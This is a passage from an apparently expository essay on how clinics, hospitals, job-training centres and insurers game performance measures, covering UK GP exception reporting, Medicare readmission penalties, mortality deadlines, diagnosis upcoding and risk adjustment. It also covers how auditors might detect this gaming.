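Gravelle and colleagues looked for both kinds of manipulation at 916 Scottish practices. They grouped practices by whether they were above or below the upper threshold in 2004/05, then compared their exceptions in 2005/06. A comparison within a single year would have been misleading, because exceptions themselves push a practice over the threshold. Practices that had fallen short could earn more by making more exceptions, especially as the price of a point had risen from £70.

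Practices that had fallen short on an indicator excepted 0.87 percentage points more of their patients than other practices did, after adjustment for factors including patients' illness, education and ethnicity. The average exception rate was 7.9 percent. Gravelle and colleagues conclude that about 11 percent of exceptions at the practices that had fallen short may have been improper.

Some of these extra exceptions were probably proper, because a practice that has just lost money has more reason than one already earning full pay to search its files for patients who should be excluded, such as those allergic to a drug. The comparison could also miss some manipulation, because a practice that passed the threshold in the first year through improper exceptions would be in the group assumed to have no incentive.

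The evidence on disease reports is weaker. Practices that had been above the threshold on all of a disease's indicators later reported about four more patients per hundred expected than practices above it on none. The difference was in the same direction for all eight diseases studied and statistically significant for four. But this could be because a well-organised practice both finds more of its diabetic patients and treats them better. *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2010), the published version of the study, concludes that practices acted on the denominator as well as the numerator.

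Most practices had no financial reason to add exceptions. On the average indicator, 91 percent of practices exceeded the upper threshold in 2005/06, and they could have treated about 12 percent fewer patients without losing pay. Gravelle and colleagues see this as a sign of altruism. Caution may explain part of it, since a practice can't be sure of its final score until the year ends. The targets were also easier to meet than the government expected. It had forecast that practices would earn 75 percent of the points in the first year, but they earned over 90 percent.

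### How many patients, and at what cost

Doran and colleagues examined exceptions at 8,229 English practices in 2008/09. The median practice excepted 4.5 percent of patients across 62 clinical indicators. Rates were lowest for measurements such as taking blood pressure (2.4 percent), higher for results such as controlling it (5.7 percent), and highest for treatments (10.0 percent). Practices excepted a median of 24.4 percent of heart disease patients from the indicator for beta blockers, a type of heart drug.

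Reasons for excepting patients were available for 37 indicators, on which the median exception rate was 2.7 percent. Logistical reasons, such as a recent diagnosis or an unavailable service, accounted for 41 percent of these exceptions, informed dissent for 30 percent, and clinical reasons for the rest. The median practice excepted 0.44 percent of patients for informed dissent, but one practice in a hundred excepted more than 5.7 percent.

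Exceptions added £30.8 million to practices' pay, which was 5.4 percent of what they earned from the clinical indicators and £3,834 for the average practice. Two mental health indicators accounted for more than a quarter of the total. One of them required doctors to assess the severity of depression, which many had found unworkable. The total includes payments for proper exceptions, so it is not an estimate of abuse. It is fairly low because most practices would have passed most upper thresholds without exceptions.

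Practices that had missed full pay on an indicator the year before excepted 2.3 percentage points more patients, and this was the strongest predictor of a high exception rate. Doran and colleagues say this raises the possibility of gaming but could partly reflect differences in how thoroughly practices record exceptions. They favour keeping the rule because many patients had used their right to refuse, including more than 100,000 people with asthma who declined a review.

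### What practice staff said

For *Exception reporting in the quality and outcomes framework*, Campbell, Hannon and Lester (2011) interviewed 24 GPs and 42 other staff at 27 practices. Most defended exception reporting as a safeguard against inappropriate treatment and said their own practice used it sparingly, partly because the local health authority might check. Only two GPs admitted to occasionally excluding patients improperly. Staff tended to think that blatant gaming happened at other practices.

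People rarely admit to misconduct in an interview, so the true number is probably higher than two. The staff were more open about timing, and said they used exceptions particularly at the end of the payment year, to meet targets they would otherwise have missed. This is not necessarily improper if each patient qualified, but it shows that money affected which exceptions they looked for.

### Raising the thresholds

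In 2006 the NHS raised some upper thresholds, which gave practices just below the new level a new reason to find exceptions. *The impact of incentives on the behaviour and performance of primary care* (McDonald, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues, 2010) studied what followed. Where the threshold rose from 50 to 60 percent, practices that had scored between those levels increased their exceptions from 15.7 to 25.9 percent, according to Anekwe's *Report to DH demands crackdown on QOF*. A change in patients' health or wishes can't easily explain a ten-point increase in a year, though some of the extra exceptions may again have been proper.

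Higher thresholds also led to more treatment. *The Tougher the Better* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2012) compared two groups of Scottish indicators, nine whose upper thresholds rose and 25 whose thresholds did not. The later version reports that performance improved by 1.8 percent on average and by 13.2 percent among the GPs who had performed worst. Excluding patients could not have produced this result, because the study counted patients treated.

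When the upper threshold for vaccinating heart disease patients against flu rose by five percentage points in England, the share vaccinated rose by 0.41 percentage points and the share excluded from the count by 0.26. Practices therefore excluded about two more patients for every three more they vaccinated. When the NHS temporarily tightened a blood pressure target for younger patients, the share prescribed drugs rose by 1.2 percentage points and the share excluded by 0.8.

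### How an auditor could tell

A practice can enter the same computer code for a real refusal and an invented one, so an auditor needs other evidence. Before a refusal counts as informed dissent, the rules require the practice to contact the patient personally and write the patient's reasons in the notes. There should also be a dated record of each invitation for patients excepted after missing three, and a description of the reaction for those excepted because of an allergy. An auditor could check a random sample of excepted patients for this evidence and telephone some of those who supposedly refused. Extreme frailty is more a matter of judgement, so a second doctor could read those patients' notes without knowing the practice's score and decide whether to except them.

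Because reading notes is slow, an auditor should start with practices whose exceptions seem aimed at raising their pay. Suppose two practices each except 20 of 100 patients. The first enters its exceptions throughout the year and would have earned full pay without them. The second is at 72 percent with two weeks left, enters all 20, and stops when it reaches exactly 90 percent. The auditor should visit the second practice, although its staff may only have been catching up on their records.

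A high exception rate is weaker evidence of improper exclusion, because some practices have more patients who qualify for an exception. Kontopantelis (2016) found that older patients, poorer patients and those with several illnesses were more likely to be excepted, and that excepted patients were more likely to die in the following year. Both proper exceptions for serious illness and improper exclusion of the sickest patients would produce this pattern.

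A low exception rate does not prove honest reporting either. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* found that in Tower Hamlets, in east London, practices that left the scheme tended to have lower exception rates than those that stayed. The practices that left may have had less reason to invent exceptions, or they may have had less reason to record real ones. The study's data could not show which exceptions were justified.

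Auditors can also calculate the score with the excepted patients included, N/P, which stays at 72 percent in the earlier example. In Scotland in 2005/06, the median practice earned 99.2 percent of the available points, while 80.2 percent of patients with a condition received the care measured by the indicators. Paying practices on N/P would again put pressure on patients who refuse treatment, but auditors can use it to find large gaps without changing anyone's pay.

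### The scheme since then

Exceptions are now called personalised care adjustments, and NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) still has a section on them. The framework is voluntary and runs in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to the British Medical Association's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026).

In 2021/22 the NHS added childhood vaccination to the scheme in England, with a 95 percent target and no exception reporting. Tilley (2022) reported in *Some GP practices could lose £66k in child immunisation payments* that one practice stood to lose £66,000. GP leaders told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that the rules were unfair to practices with many migrant families, whose children may have been vaccinated abroad on a different schedule. These complaints about lost income do not establish that any practice turned such families away.

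According to Jamie's *What the QOF changes will mean for GP practices*, some exceptions returned in 2023/24 for children outside the usual vaccination window. For 2026/27, practices that miss the fixed thresholds can earn money by improving. The BMA's *GP contract changes England 2026/27* explains that this is meant particularly for practices in deprived areas. A practice with many families who refuse vaccination can now earn something by persuading a few of them, even if it cannot reach 95 percent.

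For most of the remaining clinical indicators, the incentive to add exceptions depends on their thresholds and how much they pay. In 2025/26 NHS England removed 71 points from the scheme, moved another 141, worth about £198 million, to nine indicators for preventing heart disease and stroke, and raised upper thresholds. The BMA's *GP contract changes England 2025/26* shows that for one cholesterol indicator, the upper threshold rose from 35 to 50 percent and the maximum from 16 to 44 points. Pulse's *Global sum increases by 5.4% for GP practices in 2026/27* gives the 2025/26 price as £225.49 a point, which made full marks on this indicator worth nearly £10,000 to an average practice. If practices responded as they did in 2006, they both treated and excepted more patients.

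## Changing the definition, the time window or the diagnosis code

A family doctor who excepts a patient changes which cases count. An agent can also influence the measurement without changing the list of cases. The agent often has a say in what counts as the event, when to check for it and how to classify each case.

Suppose a health department judges hospitals on how many heart failure patients are readmitted within 30 days, after adjusting for how ill they were. When a patient returns on day 29, a hospital can keep him overnight without formally admitting him, or delay the admission until day 31. It can also admit him at once and list more illnesses in his record, which makes his readmission look more predictable. Each choice improves the hospital's figures without giving him better care.

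### How Medicare penalises readmissions

Medicare has judged hospitals in roughly this way since Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) sets out the rules. The programme first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. It counts unplanned readmissions within 30 days for almost any reason. Penalties started in October 2012, capped at 1 percent of a hospital's base Medicare payments, and the cap later rose to 3 percent.

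Gupta (2020), in *Online Appendix*, gives the penalty rate as

(1/B) × Σ max(0, r − 1) × b.

The sum runs over the penalised conditions. For each one, r is the hospital's readmission rate divided by the rate expected of an average hospital with similar patients, and b is what Medicare pays the hospital for patients with that condition. B is what Medicare pays the hospital for all patients.

This formula makes each extra readmission expensive. Suppose a hospital treats 100 heart failure patients and an average hospital would readmit 20 of them. If 21 are readmitted, r is 1.05, and the hospital loses 5 percent of its payments for the 100 patients, or the price of five admissions. MedPAC estimates the penalty for one excess heart failure readmission at almost five times the cost of the first admission.

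### Keeping returning patients under observation

Observation is a billing category for hospital patients who may not need to be admitted. Medicare treats them as outpatients, although many stay in the same wards as admitted patients and see the same staff. If a hospital keeps a returning patient under observation, the stay does not count as a readmission. In *Lower Hospital Readmissions a Mere Label Change, Analysis Says*, Lauerman (2015) reported some researchers' claim that this billing gimmick explained most of the fall in readmissions and left patients paying more of the bill.

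Figures for all returns to hospital give the charge some support. Wadhera and colleagues studied more than 3 million Medicare hospital stays for the three conditions between 2012 and 2015. According to Boggs, readmissions fell by 23 per month per 100,000 discharges, but observation stays rose by 22 and emergency visits that ended with the patient going home rose by 23. BIDMC's *Revisits Have Increased Since Implementation of Program Intended to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019) quotes Wadhera's argument that better care after discharge should have reduced the total.

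Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, counted observation stays both as first stays and as returns. Counted this way, the readmission rate for the three conditions fell by 0.66 percentage points between the 15 months before the programme and the first three years of penalties, compared with 1.48 points when observation stays were left out. On these figures, the growth of observation accounts for about 55 percent of the 1.48-point fall.

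Most of that growth probably had a cause other than the penalties. A second study by the same team, *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023), compared the penalised conditions with similar ones that carried no penalty. Observation grew in both groups, from 2.2 to 4.0 percent of hospital stays for the penalised conditions and from 4.2 to 5.8 percent for the others. One likely cause is that Medicare's auditors had begun to demand money back for short admissions that they thought should have been observation stays. They identified nearly $3.65 billion of overpayments in fiscal 2013, far more than hospitals have lost in readmission penalties in any year.

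Wright and colleagues add that hospitals would lose money by relabelling patients to avoid the penalty, because an observation stay can pay over 75 percent less than an admission. This argument is weaker for a hospital with more readmissions than average, since avoiding one heart failure readmission could save it almost five times what an admission pays.

MedPAC also doubts that the penalty drove the growth in observation, because observation grew about as fast among patients who had not recently been in hospital. According to Sabbatini and colleagues, *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2016) found no link between hospitals' greater use of observation and falling readmissions.

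Researchers disagree more about the size of the effect. MedPAC found that observation offset only a small share of the fall in readmissions, while NEJM Journal Watch describes a study in which observation offset 75 percent of the fall in avoidable hospitalisations. Whatever the motive, the measure misses many returns. At a Milwaukee hospital network between 2015 and 2023, 27 percent of returns within 30 days were emergency visits or observation stays (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025, *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*).

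### Deaths just after the deadline

Surgical death rates commonly count deaths within 30 days of the operation. Intensive care can keep a dying patient alive longer than that, so the count misses many deaths that surgery caused. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* examines cancer operations in a national Japanese database. The 30-day rate captured 39 percent of surgery-related deaths after removal of the gullet and 53 percent after removal of the right side of the colon. The count had to run for 120 to 150 days to capture at least 90 percent.

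If surgical teams postpone deaths past the 30-day deadline, deaths should jump just after it. *Temporal Changes in Survival After Cardiac Surgery Are Associated with the Thirty-Day Mortality Benchmark* (Maxwell and colleagues, 2014) looked for this jump in American records of major heart surgery and found that survival worsened at about day 30. But a surgeon and a family may also agree to try a month of treatment before stopping, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone delayed a death to protect a score.

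For transplant centres, the important date is the first anniversary of the operation. In 2019 Caroline Chen of ProPublica reported on a man who suffered brain damage during a heart transplant at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey and never woke up. The programme was worried about its one-year survival rate, and in recorded meetings its director told staff that they needed to keep the man alive so that he would count as a one-year survivor. In a programme with 40 transplants in its count, postponing one death past the anniversary raises the survival rate by 2.5 percentage points.

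Unlike refusing a hard case, this practice harms the patient by giving him more treatment than he or his family might have chosen, and the family may not know why. One case is weak evidence of how common the practice is. A sharp rise in deaths in the thirteenth month across many centres would be much better evidence.

### England's four-hour limit

A deadline can distort the figures and still help patients. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours, and staff moved many patients in the last minutes before the limit. A patient moved at 3 hours 55 minutes instead of 4 hours 5 minutes counts as a success rather than a failure, but has waited only ten minutes less.

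Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the cluster of departures just before four hours to estimate what would have happened without the limit. They found that the limit shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and led doctors to admit some patients they would otherwise have sent home. Deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14 percent, which the researchers attribute more to the shorter waits than to the extra admissions. Staff working faster therefore accounted for part of the cluster.

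### Choosing the day on which trainees count

American job training centres could choose the date on which a trainee's employment was measured. In the book by Heckman and colleagues, Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke describe how this worked in the first decade of the federal programme, which began in the 1980s. The programme recorded whether a trainee had a job on the day the centre formally closed the file, which could be up to 90 days after the training ended. The best strategy was to close the file as soon as the trainee had a job or, failing that, when the 90 days ran out.

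Courty and Marschke estimate that choosing the date on which trainees were counted raised the reported employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent, so about a fifth of the reported successes depended on that choice. Those trainees did have jobs when they were counted, but about a quarter of all trainees with a job at that point were no longer in the same job three months later.

The centres also shifted failures between years. Suppose a centre needs an employment rate of 60 percent to win an award. On the last day of the year, it has closed 100 files and still has 20 open for trainees who have finished but are unemployed.

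- If 75 of the 100 had jobs, the centre can close all 20 files and still finish at 62.5 percent.
- If 66 had jobs, it can close ten files, which brings it to exactly 60 percent, and leave the other ten for next year.
- If 55 had jobs, it has already lost the award, so it closes all 20 and starts the next year without them.

Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the centres' records. The practice took effort and did some harm. Centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of their year, and people who trained in June gained less in earnings. The centres that timed their files most also raised trainees' earnings less.

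The government later switched to checking employment at a set time after the trainee left, so centres could no longer pick the date. But Courty and Marschke found signs that some centres gave former trainees short-term help, such as a transport allowance, to keep them in work until the check.

### Recorded risk factors in New York heart surgery

A surgeon can improve a risk-adjusted death rate by recording more illness, which raises the number of deaths the risk model predicts. Suppose 6 of a surgeon's patients died and the model predicted 6. If the surgeon records lung disease in 50 more patients, and each entry adds one percentage point to that patient's predicted risk of death, the prediction rises to 6.5. The same 6 deaths are now about 8 percent fewer than predicted.

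Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld showed in 1995 that recorded illness among New York's bypass patients had risen sharply between 1989 and 1991. The share recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 percent, congestive heart failure from 1.7 to 7.6 percent, and kidney failure from 0.4 to 2.8 percent.

Using the state's own figures, Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the actual death rate fell from 3.52 percent in 1989 to 2.78 percent in 1992, a drop of 21 percent. The risk-adjusted rate fell from 4.17 to 2.45 percent, a drop of 41 percent. If patients' predicted risk had stayed the same, both rates would have fallen by 21 percent, so roughly half of the adjusted improvement came from the rise in predicted risk.

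Some patients may have been sicker, but illness can hardly have increased this quickly in two years. Dranove and colleagues' spending figures even suggest that bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were getting healthier in the early 1990s.

Much of the new recording may still have been accurate. Surgeons had little reason to note every case of lung disease before the state began to use the information, so the 1989 figures were probably too low. But some surgeons may have stretched a loose definition to include patients with a mild cough. The statewide totals do not show how much of the increase came from each, so an auditor would have to compare the entries with patients' medical notes.

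### A longer claim form

Much of the extra recording in the readmissions programme came from a change to Medicare's electronic claim form. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for nine or ten diagnoses. From January 2011, most hospitals used a new version with room for 25.

In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, Ody, Msall and colleagues found that in November 2010, 81 percent of the admissions they examined listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later only 15 percent did, and 70 percent listed eleven or more. The longer lists made patients look sicker, so the same number of readmissions looked like a better result.

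To remove this effect, the researchers ignored every diagnosis after the ninth. With this limit, the decline in adjusted readmissions sped up by 0.54 percentage points a year after the programme was announced, compared with 1.04 points when all diagnoses were included. The longer form therefore accounts for 48 percent of the apparent improvement.

Ibrahim and colleagues had earlier attributed 63 percent of the reduction to coding. The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that recorded secondary diagnoses rose by 39 percent at hospitals subject to the penalty and by 20 percent at others. Ody and colleagues point out that patients at the penalised hospitals had more illnesses, so the old limit on recorded diagnoses had left out more of these. This could explain the larger rise without deliberate extra coding, although private Medicare insurers do record extra diagnoses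 for money.

Ody and colleagues' explanation is the better one for most of the change, because the jump came in the month the form changed. Gaming would also have been difficult, because the programme's risk scores rely mainly on diagnoses from the year before the admission and leave out many that a hospital records only during it. Fuller coding at every hospital would not have reduced penalties much either, since Medicare compares hospitals with one another. The fuller coding mainly misled people who compared one year with another. The added diagnoses therefore probably made the records more complete, and there is little sign that many were false.

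### How much of the fall in readmissions was real

The unadjusted readmission rate also fell, and recording extra diagnoses cannot lower that rate. MedPAC puts unplanned readmissions for all conditions at 16.7 percent in 2010 and 15.6 percent in 2016, after correcting an error that had made the fall look larger. It also thinks hospital patients really did become sicker, because doctors were treating more of the milder cases without admitting them. Initial admissions for pneumonia fell by 21.9 percent per person between 2010 and 2017. Risk adjustment should give hospitals some credit for treating sicker patients.

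It is less clear whether the penalty caused the fall. After removing the effect of the longer form, Ody and colleagues still found that readmissions improved by an extra 1.35 percentage points over 30 months. But readmissions fell by a similar proportion for conditions and hospitals that the programme did not cover. Either the penalty had no effect, or it changed care throughout the system by about half as much as earlier studies had estimated.

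Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that faced different penalties and found a larger effect. In this study, hospitals' responses to the penalty accounted for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and also lowered deaths from heart attacks. Better care explained about half of the decrease in readmissions, and the rest came from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

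An earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* reports that hospitals admitted fewer returning patients when the admission could add to a penalty, but not when it couldn't. This goes beyond relabelling, because a patient who needed a hospital bed may have gone home instead. The paper also reports suggestive evidence that the affected patients were harmed.

Ziedan and Kaestner (2021) disagree in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, arguing that most earlier methods were unreliable. Their own estimates suggest that the programme had little effect. Results from later years are more favourable to the penalty. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* reports that hospitals with more money at stake improved more between 2016 and 2019. About a third of that pattern came from the tendency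 of unusually bad results to return towards the average. The longer claim form cannot explain the rest, because hospitals had already been using it for years.

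## Adjusting outcomes for risk, and why the incentive remains

New York adjusted heart surgeons' patient death rates for risk, and regulators did the same for American transplant centres, yet many surgeons and centres still turned hard cases away. Some may have misjudged the adjustment, as transplant centres seem to have done with high-risk kidneys. But others had a sound reason to refuse hard cases, because risk adjustment can only correct for recorded risks.

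### How the adjustment works

New York's method for bypass surgery, set out in New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018), is typical. Hospitals send the department about 40 facts about each patient, such as age and whether the kidneys have failed. From thousands of recent operations, statisticians work out which facts predict death and how much weight each deserves. They can then calculate an expected risk for every patient, usually with a logistic regression:

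pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x terms are patient i's recorded traits, the b terms are their weights, and a sets the starting level. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

Adding up these risks gives the number of deaths to expect if the surgeon's results were exactly as good as the state's as a whole. The observed-to-expected ratio is then

O/E = (number of deaths) / Σ pᵢ.

Statisticians also call it the standardised mortality ratio, as in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*. A ratio above 1 means more deaths than expected. New York multiplies it by the statewide death rate, which was 1.56 percent in 2015, and publishes the result as the risk-adjusted rate. Four of the state's 38 hospitals had these results that year:

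| Hospital | Bypass operations | Deaths | Actual rate | Expected rate | Risk-adjusted rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo General | 474 | 10 | 2.11% | 1.25% | 2.62% | 1.26–4.82% |
| Maimonides | 255 | 8 | 3.14% | 2.28% | 2.14% | 0.92–4.22% |
| University Hospital, Upstate | 31 | 1 | 3.23% | 1.06% | 4.75% | 0.06–26.44% |
| University Hospital, Brooklyn | 36 | 6 | 16.67% | 2.06% | 12.60% | 4.60–27.43% |

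Maimonides had a higher death rate than Buffalo General, but its patients were sicker, and its risk-adjusted rate was lower.

A risk-adjusted payment uses predicted costs instead of predicted deaths. For Medicare's private plans, the basic formula is

payment = risk score × benchmark.

The benchmark is the county's payment for someone with the average score, which is 1. If the benchmark is $12,000, the insurer receives $7,200 for a member with a score of 0.6 and $30,000 for a member with a score of 2.5.

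If the model predicts a patient's risk correctly, an average surgeon can accept that patient, however high the risk, without expecting a worse adjusted rate.

### Two patients with the same predicted risk

Suppose Clara and David have identical records, and the model gives each a 5 percent risk of dying from a bypass. The surgeon who examines them learns that Clara walks several miles a day and that David struggles to cross the room, and correctly judges that Clara's risk is 2 percent and David's is 12 percent. Compared with the prediction, operating on Clara improves the surgeon's expected result by 3 percentage points, and operating on David worsens it by 7.

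The model may still be right on average. If 70 of every 100 patients with this record are like Clara and 30 are like David, their average risk is 5 percent. A surgeon who operates on all 100 should expect 5 deaths, for a ratio of 1. A surgeon who refuses the 30 should expect 1.4 deaths against a prediction of 3.5, for a ratio of 0.4. The second surgeon would seem to have prevented 60 percent of the predicted deaths, even though both operate equally well.

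More generally, if q is the risk the surgeon sees and p is the risk the model predicts, accepting a patient improves the surgeon's expected ratio when q/p is lower than the current ratio. An average surgeon therefore benefits from accepting a patient with a predicted risk of 20 percent and a true risk of 15 percent, even though that patient is much more likely to die than David. Surgeons then select patients by traits the formula omits instead of those it includes. David may also gain more from surgery than Clara does, which the formula does not take into account.

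New York's health department also leaves patients in cardiogenic shock out of its surgery reports, partly because the registry's data do not always show how great their risk is. The exclusion removed 610 operations over three years, or 1 percent of the total. But a department can only exclude a group it can define, and the registry has no category for patients who struggle to cross a room.

The same report lists refined criteria for choosing patients as one of the improvements hospitals made after publication. Some hospitals may have stopped performing futile operations, but others may have learned to spot patients like David.

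Even a risk-adjustment model that included every relevant risk factor would leave some hospitals with a reason to avoid high-risk patients. Suppose a hospital matches the state average for low-risk patients, of whom 1 percent die, but loses 12 percent of its high-risk patients when the average is 10 percent. With 50 patients of each kind, it should expect 6.5 deaths against a predicted 5.5, a ratio of 1.18. With 90 low-risk patients and 10 high-risk ones, the ratio falls to 1.11. The high-risk patients it turned away would benefit if a better hospital took them.

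### What insurers did when Medicare began paying more for the sick

Before 2004, Medicare based its payments to private plans almost entirely on traits such as age, sex and whether a member had Medicaid. These traits explained about 1 percent of the variation in people's costs. In 2004 Medicare introduced a formula that used 70 disease categories and explained about 11 percent of the variation. The formula made up 30 percent of a member's risk score that year, 50 percent in 2005, 75 percent in 2006 and the whole score from 2007.

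Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, studied what happened next. They used a national survey linked to Medicare's records, which covered more than 55,000 people between 1994 and 2006. Insurers did not have to report what their members cost, so the researchers looked at people who spent a full year in traditional Medicare and then joined a private plan. They calculated the score that each person would have had under the new formula, including in the years before it existed. Then they compared the joiners with people who stayed in traditional Medicare:

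| Joiners compared with stayers | Before 2004 | Change from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (the average was about 1.15) | 0.305 lower | Rose by 0.106 |
| Medicare spending in the year before joining | $2,847 lower | Fell by $173, which could easily be chance |
| The same spending, compared with people who had the same risk score | About equal | Fell by $1,218 |

After 2004, private plans attracted people with more recorded illness, which closed about a third of the gap in risk scores with traditional Medicare. But among people with the same score, the plans now attracted those who were cheaper to cover. These changes roughly cancelled out, so new members were still about as cheap as before relative to people in traditional Medicare, but their higher scores entitled insurers to larger payments. The cost gap between the two groups of patients also did not narrow in more than 8 million hospital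 records from twelve states.

To estimate the effect on overpayment for all members, Brown and colleagues used deaths as a stand-in for costs. Whether someone died during the year explained 15 percent of the variation in costs, more than the risk score did. Private plans' members were less likely to die than their scores implied, and this gap grew by 0.6 percentage points after 2004. They estimate that this increased overpayment by $317 per member per year. Medicare also raised its payments to all plans in those years, partly to soften the change, which brought the total increase to between $736 and $988.

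The finding that people joining private plans came to cost less relative to their risk scores is reasonably secure, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Only 464 of the recorded moves into private plans came after the change, and the $1,218 estimate has a standard error of $604. The overpayment figure is even less certain, because it assumes that deaths and costs are related in private plans as they are in traditional Medicare. The study therefore gives better evidence that risk adjustment failed to reduce overpayment than that risk adjustment increased it.

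Some people may have joined because they preferred private plans, but one comparison suggests that insurers influenced who joined. The formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in one category, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in that category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. Insurers had a reason to respond to this error in Medicare's formula, and patients did not.

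Insurers could also wait for unprofitable members to leave. Park, Basu and colleagues found in *Service-Level Selection* that after the change insurers did less to avoid costly people, but members who were costly for their level of illness left more often. Insurers had raised charges most for the services those members needed. The researchers estimated that this moved $5.2 billion of costs to the government.

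Studies of the following years disagree. A 2012 study by McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse found that selection had fallen by 2007–2008, while MedPAC found it almost unchanged. Brown and colleagues suggest that higher payments could explain a fall. Even without any selection, Medicare was by then paying plans 13 to 14 percent more than traditional Medicare would have cost, and a plan has less reason to select its enrollees when it can profit from nearly all of them.

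### Why costs that vary more leave more room for selection

People with few illnesses all cost roughly the same, but people with a serious disease can cost very different amounts. Brown and colleagues show why this matters with an example of three equally large groups. Here the figures are in dollars:

| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer under treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $5,000 | $6,000 | $13,000 |
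| Surplus if Medicare pays $8,000 for everyone | $3,000 | $2,000 | −$5,000 |
| Risk-adjusted payment | $5,000 | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| Surplus with the risk-adjusted payment | $0 | $3,500 | −$3,500 |

Suppose an insurer spends $1,000 to attract a healthy person and $2,000 to attract someone in remission from cancer, for instance through targeted advertising. With a flat payment, the insurer recruits healthy people, and Medicare overpays by $3,000 for each. With risk adjustment, it recruits people in remission, who cost less to treat than other cancer patients, and the overpayment rises to $3,500. The insurer's profit falls from $2,000 to $1,500 per person, because it spends $1,000 more on recruiting and receives only $500 more in overpayment.

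The result depends on how widely costs vary. If the two kinds of cancer patient cost $7,000 and $12,000 instead, the insurer still recruits those in remission, but Medicare overpays by only $2,500, so risk adjustment saves it money.

Costs vary enough among people with the same risk score that insurers can still profit by avoiding the most expensive ones. Medicare paid about $3,500 for someone with a risk score of 0.5, so it could not overpay by more than that. Among people with a score of 2, an insurer that avoided the most expensive tenth would gain more than $5,000 per member on average, and among those with a score of 5, about $9,000. Thomas Scully, who ran Medicare's agency from 2001 to 2003, later said that insurers now wanted to find a $50,000 patient, since nobody can make an $8,000 margin on an $8,000 payment.

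The new formula changed which people were profitable but not how many. About 77 percent of people cost less than predicted under both the old formula and the new one. The very sickest stayed unattractive because payments under the new formula were still nearly $6,000 too low, on average, for the 1 percent of people with the highest scores.

### Chance in small caseloads

Risk adjustment does not remove the effect of luck. The Upstate hospital performed 31 bypasses and had one death, which gave it a risk-adjusted death rate three times the state's. If that patient had lived, the hospital's rate would have been zero. The New York State Department of Health could distinguish only one of the 38 hospitals from the state average with confidence, University Hospital in Brooklyn, where six patients died and the model predicted fewer than one death.

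Death rates are most useful for judging hospitals on bypass surgery, because hospitals do so much of it. Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) calculated how many operations a hospital needs to do before its death rate is a useful measure of its quality. For bypasses the minimum was 219, and 90 percent of hospitals reached it. For hip replacement, which few patients die from, the minimum was 2,668, and fewer than 1 percent of hospitals reached it. Only 2 percent of hospitals reached the minimum for surgery to remove part of the pancreas.

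A record of no deaths can be as misleading as a poor record. MDedge describes a study of hospitals that had recorded no deaths from certain operations. These hospitals had treated fewer patients than others, and their later results were generally no better. Their later death rate after surgery for pancreatic cancer was higher, at 11.2 percent compared with 8.7 percent elsewhere.

### Risk factors that the agent records

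Medicare's old formula relied on facts that an insurer could hardly change, such as a member's age, and it explained very little of the variation in members' spending. Adding diagnoses improved the formula, but they come from doctors and insurers, who gain when they record more of them. Any designer of a risk model faces this trade-off, because dropping a diagnosis that insurers exaggerate also removes information about people who really have the disease.

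Auditors can limit the exaggeration of patients' illnesses. New York checks samples of medical records and makes hospitals correct serious errors, though recorded illness still rose sharply when its reports began. According to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026), CMS proposed changes in November 2026 to its audits of private plans' diagnoses, and estimates that the changes could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments. Medicare's uniform cut to plans' risk scores is cheaper than auditing. But MedPAC estimates that in 2024 the cut was larger than the extra coding at plans with 16 percent of members, while eight insurers' scores were more than 20 percent too high.

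An honestly recorded risk factor can also indicate different levels of risk in different hospitals. Suppose a model adds 4 percentage points to the predicted risk of death for an emergency admission, which is the true average. One hospital admits only the sickest emergency patients, whose extra risk is 6 points. Another also admits milder cases, so its average extra risk is 2 points. If each treats 100 emergency patients equally well, the first will have about two more deaths than predicted and the second about two fewer.

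Statisticians call it the constant risk fallacy to assume that a risk factor has the same effect in every hospital. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* cites research by Mohammed and colleagues on a British model of hospital deaths. They found that the effects of other illnesses and of the type of admission varied considerably between hospitals. Differences in coding and admission habits could explain this without any difference in care. Adjustment can then make a comparison less fair than the raw figures, and a larger caseload would not correct the error, because it is the same for every patient.

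### Whether to adjust for poverty

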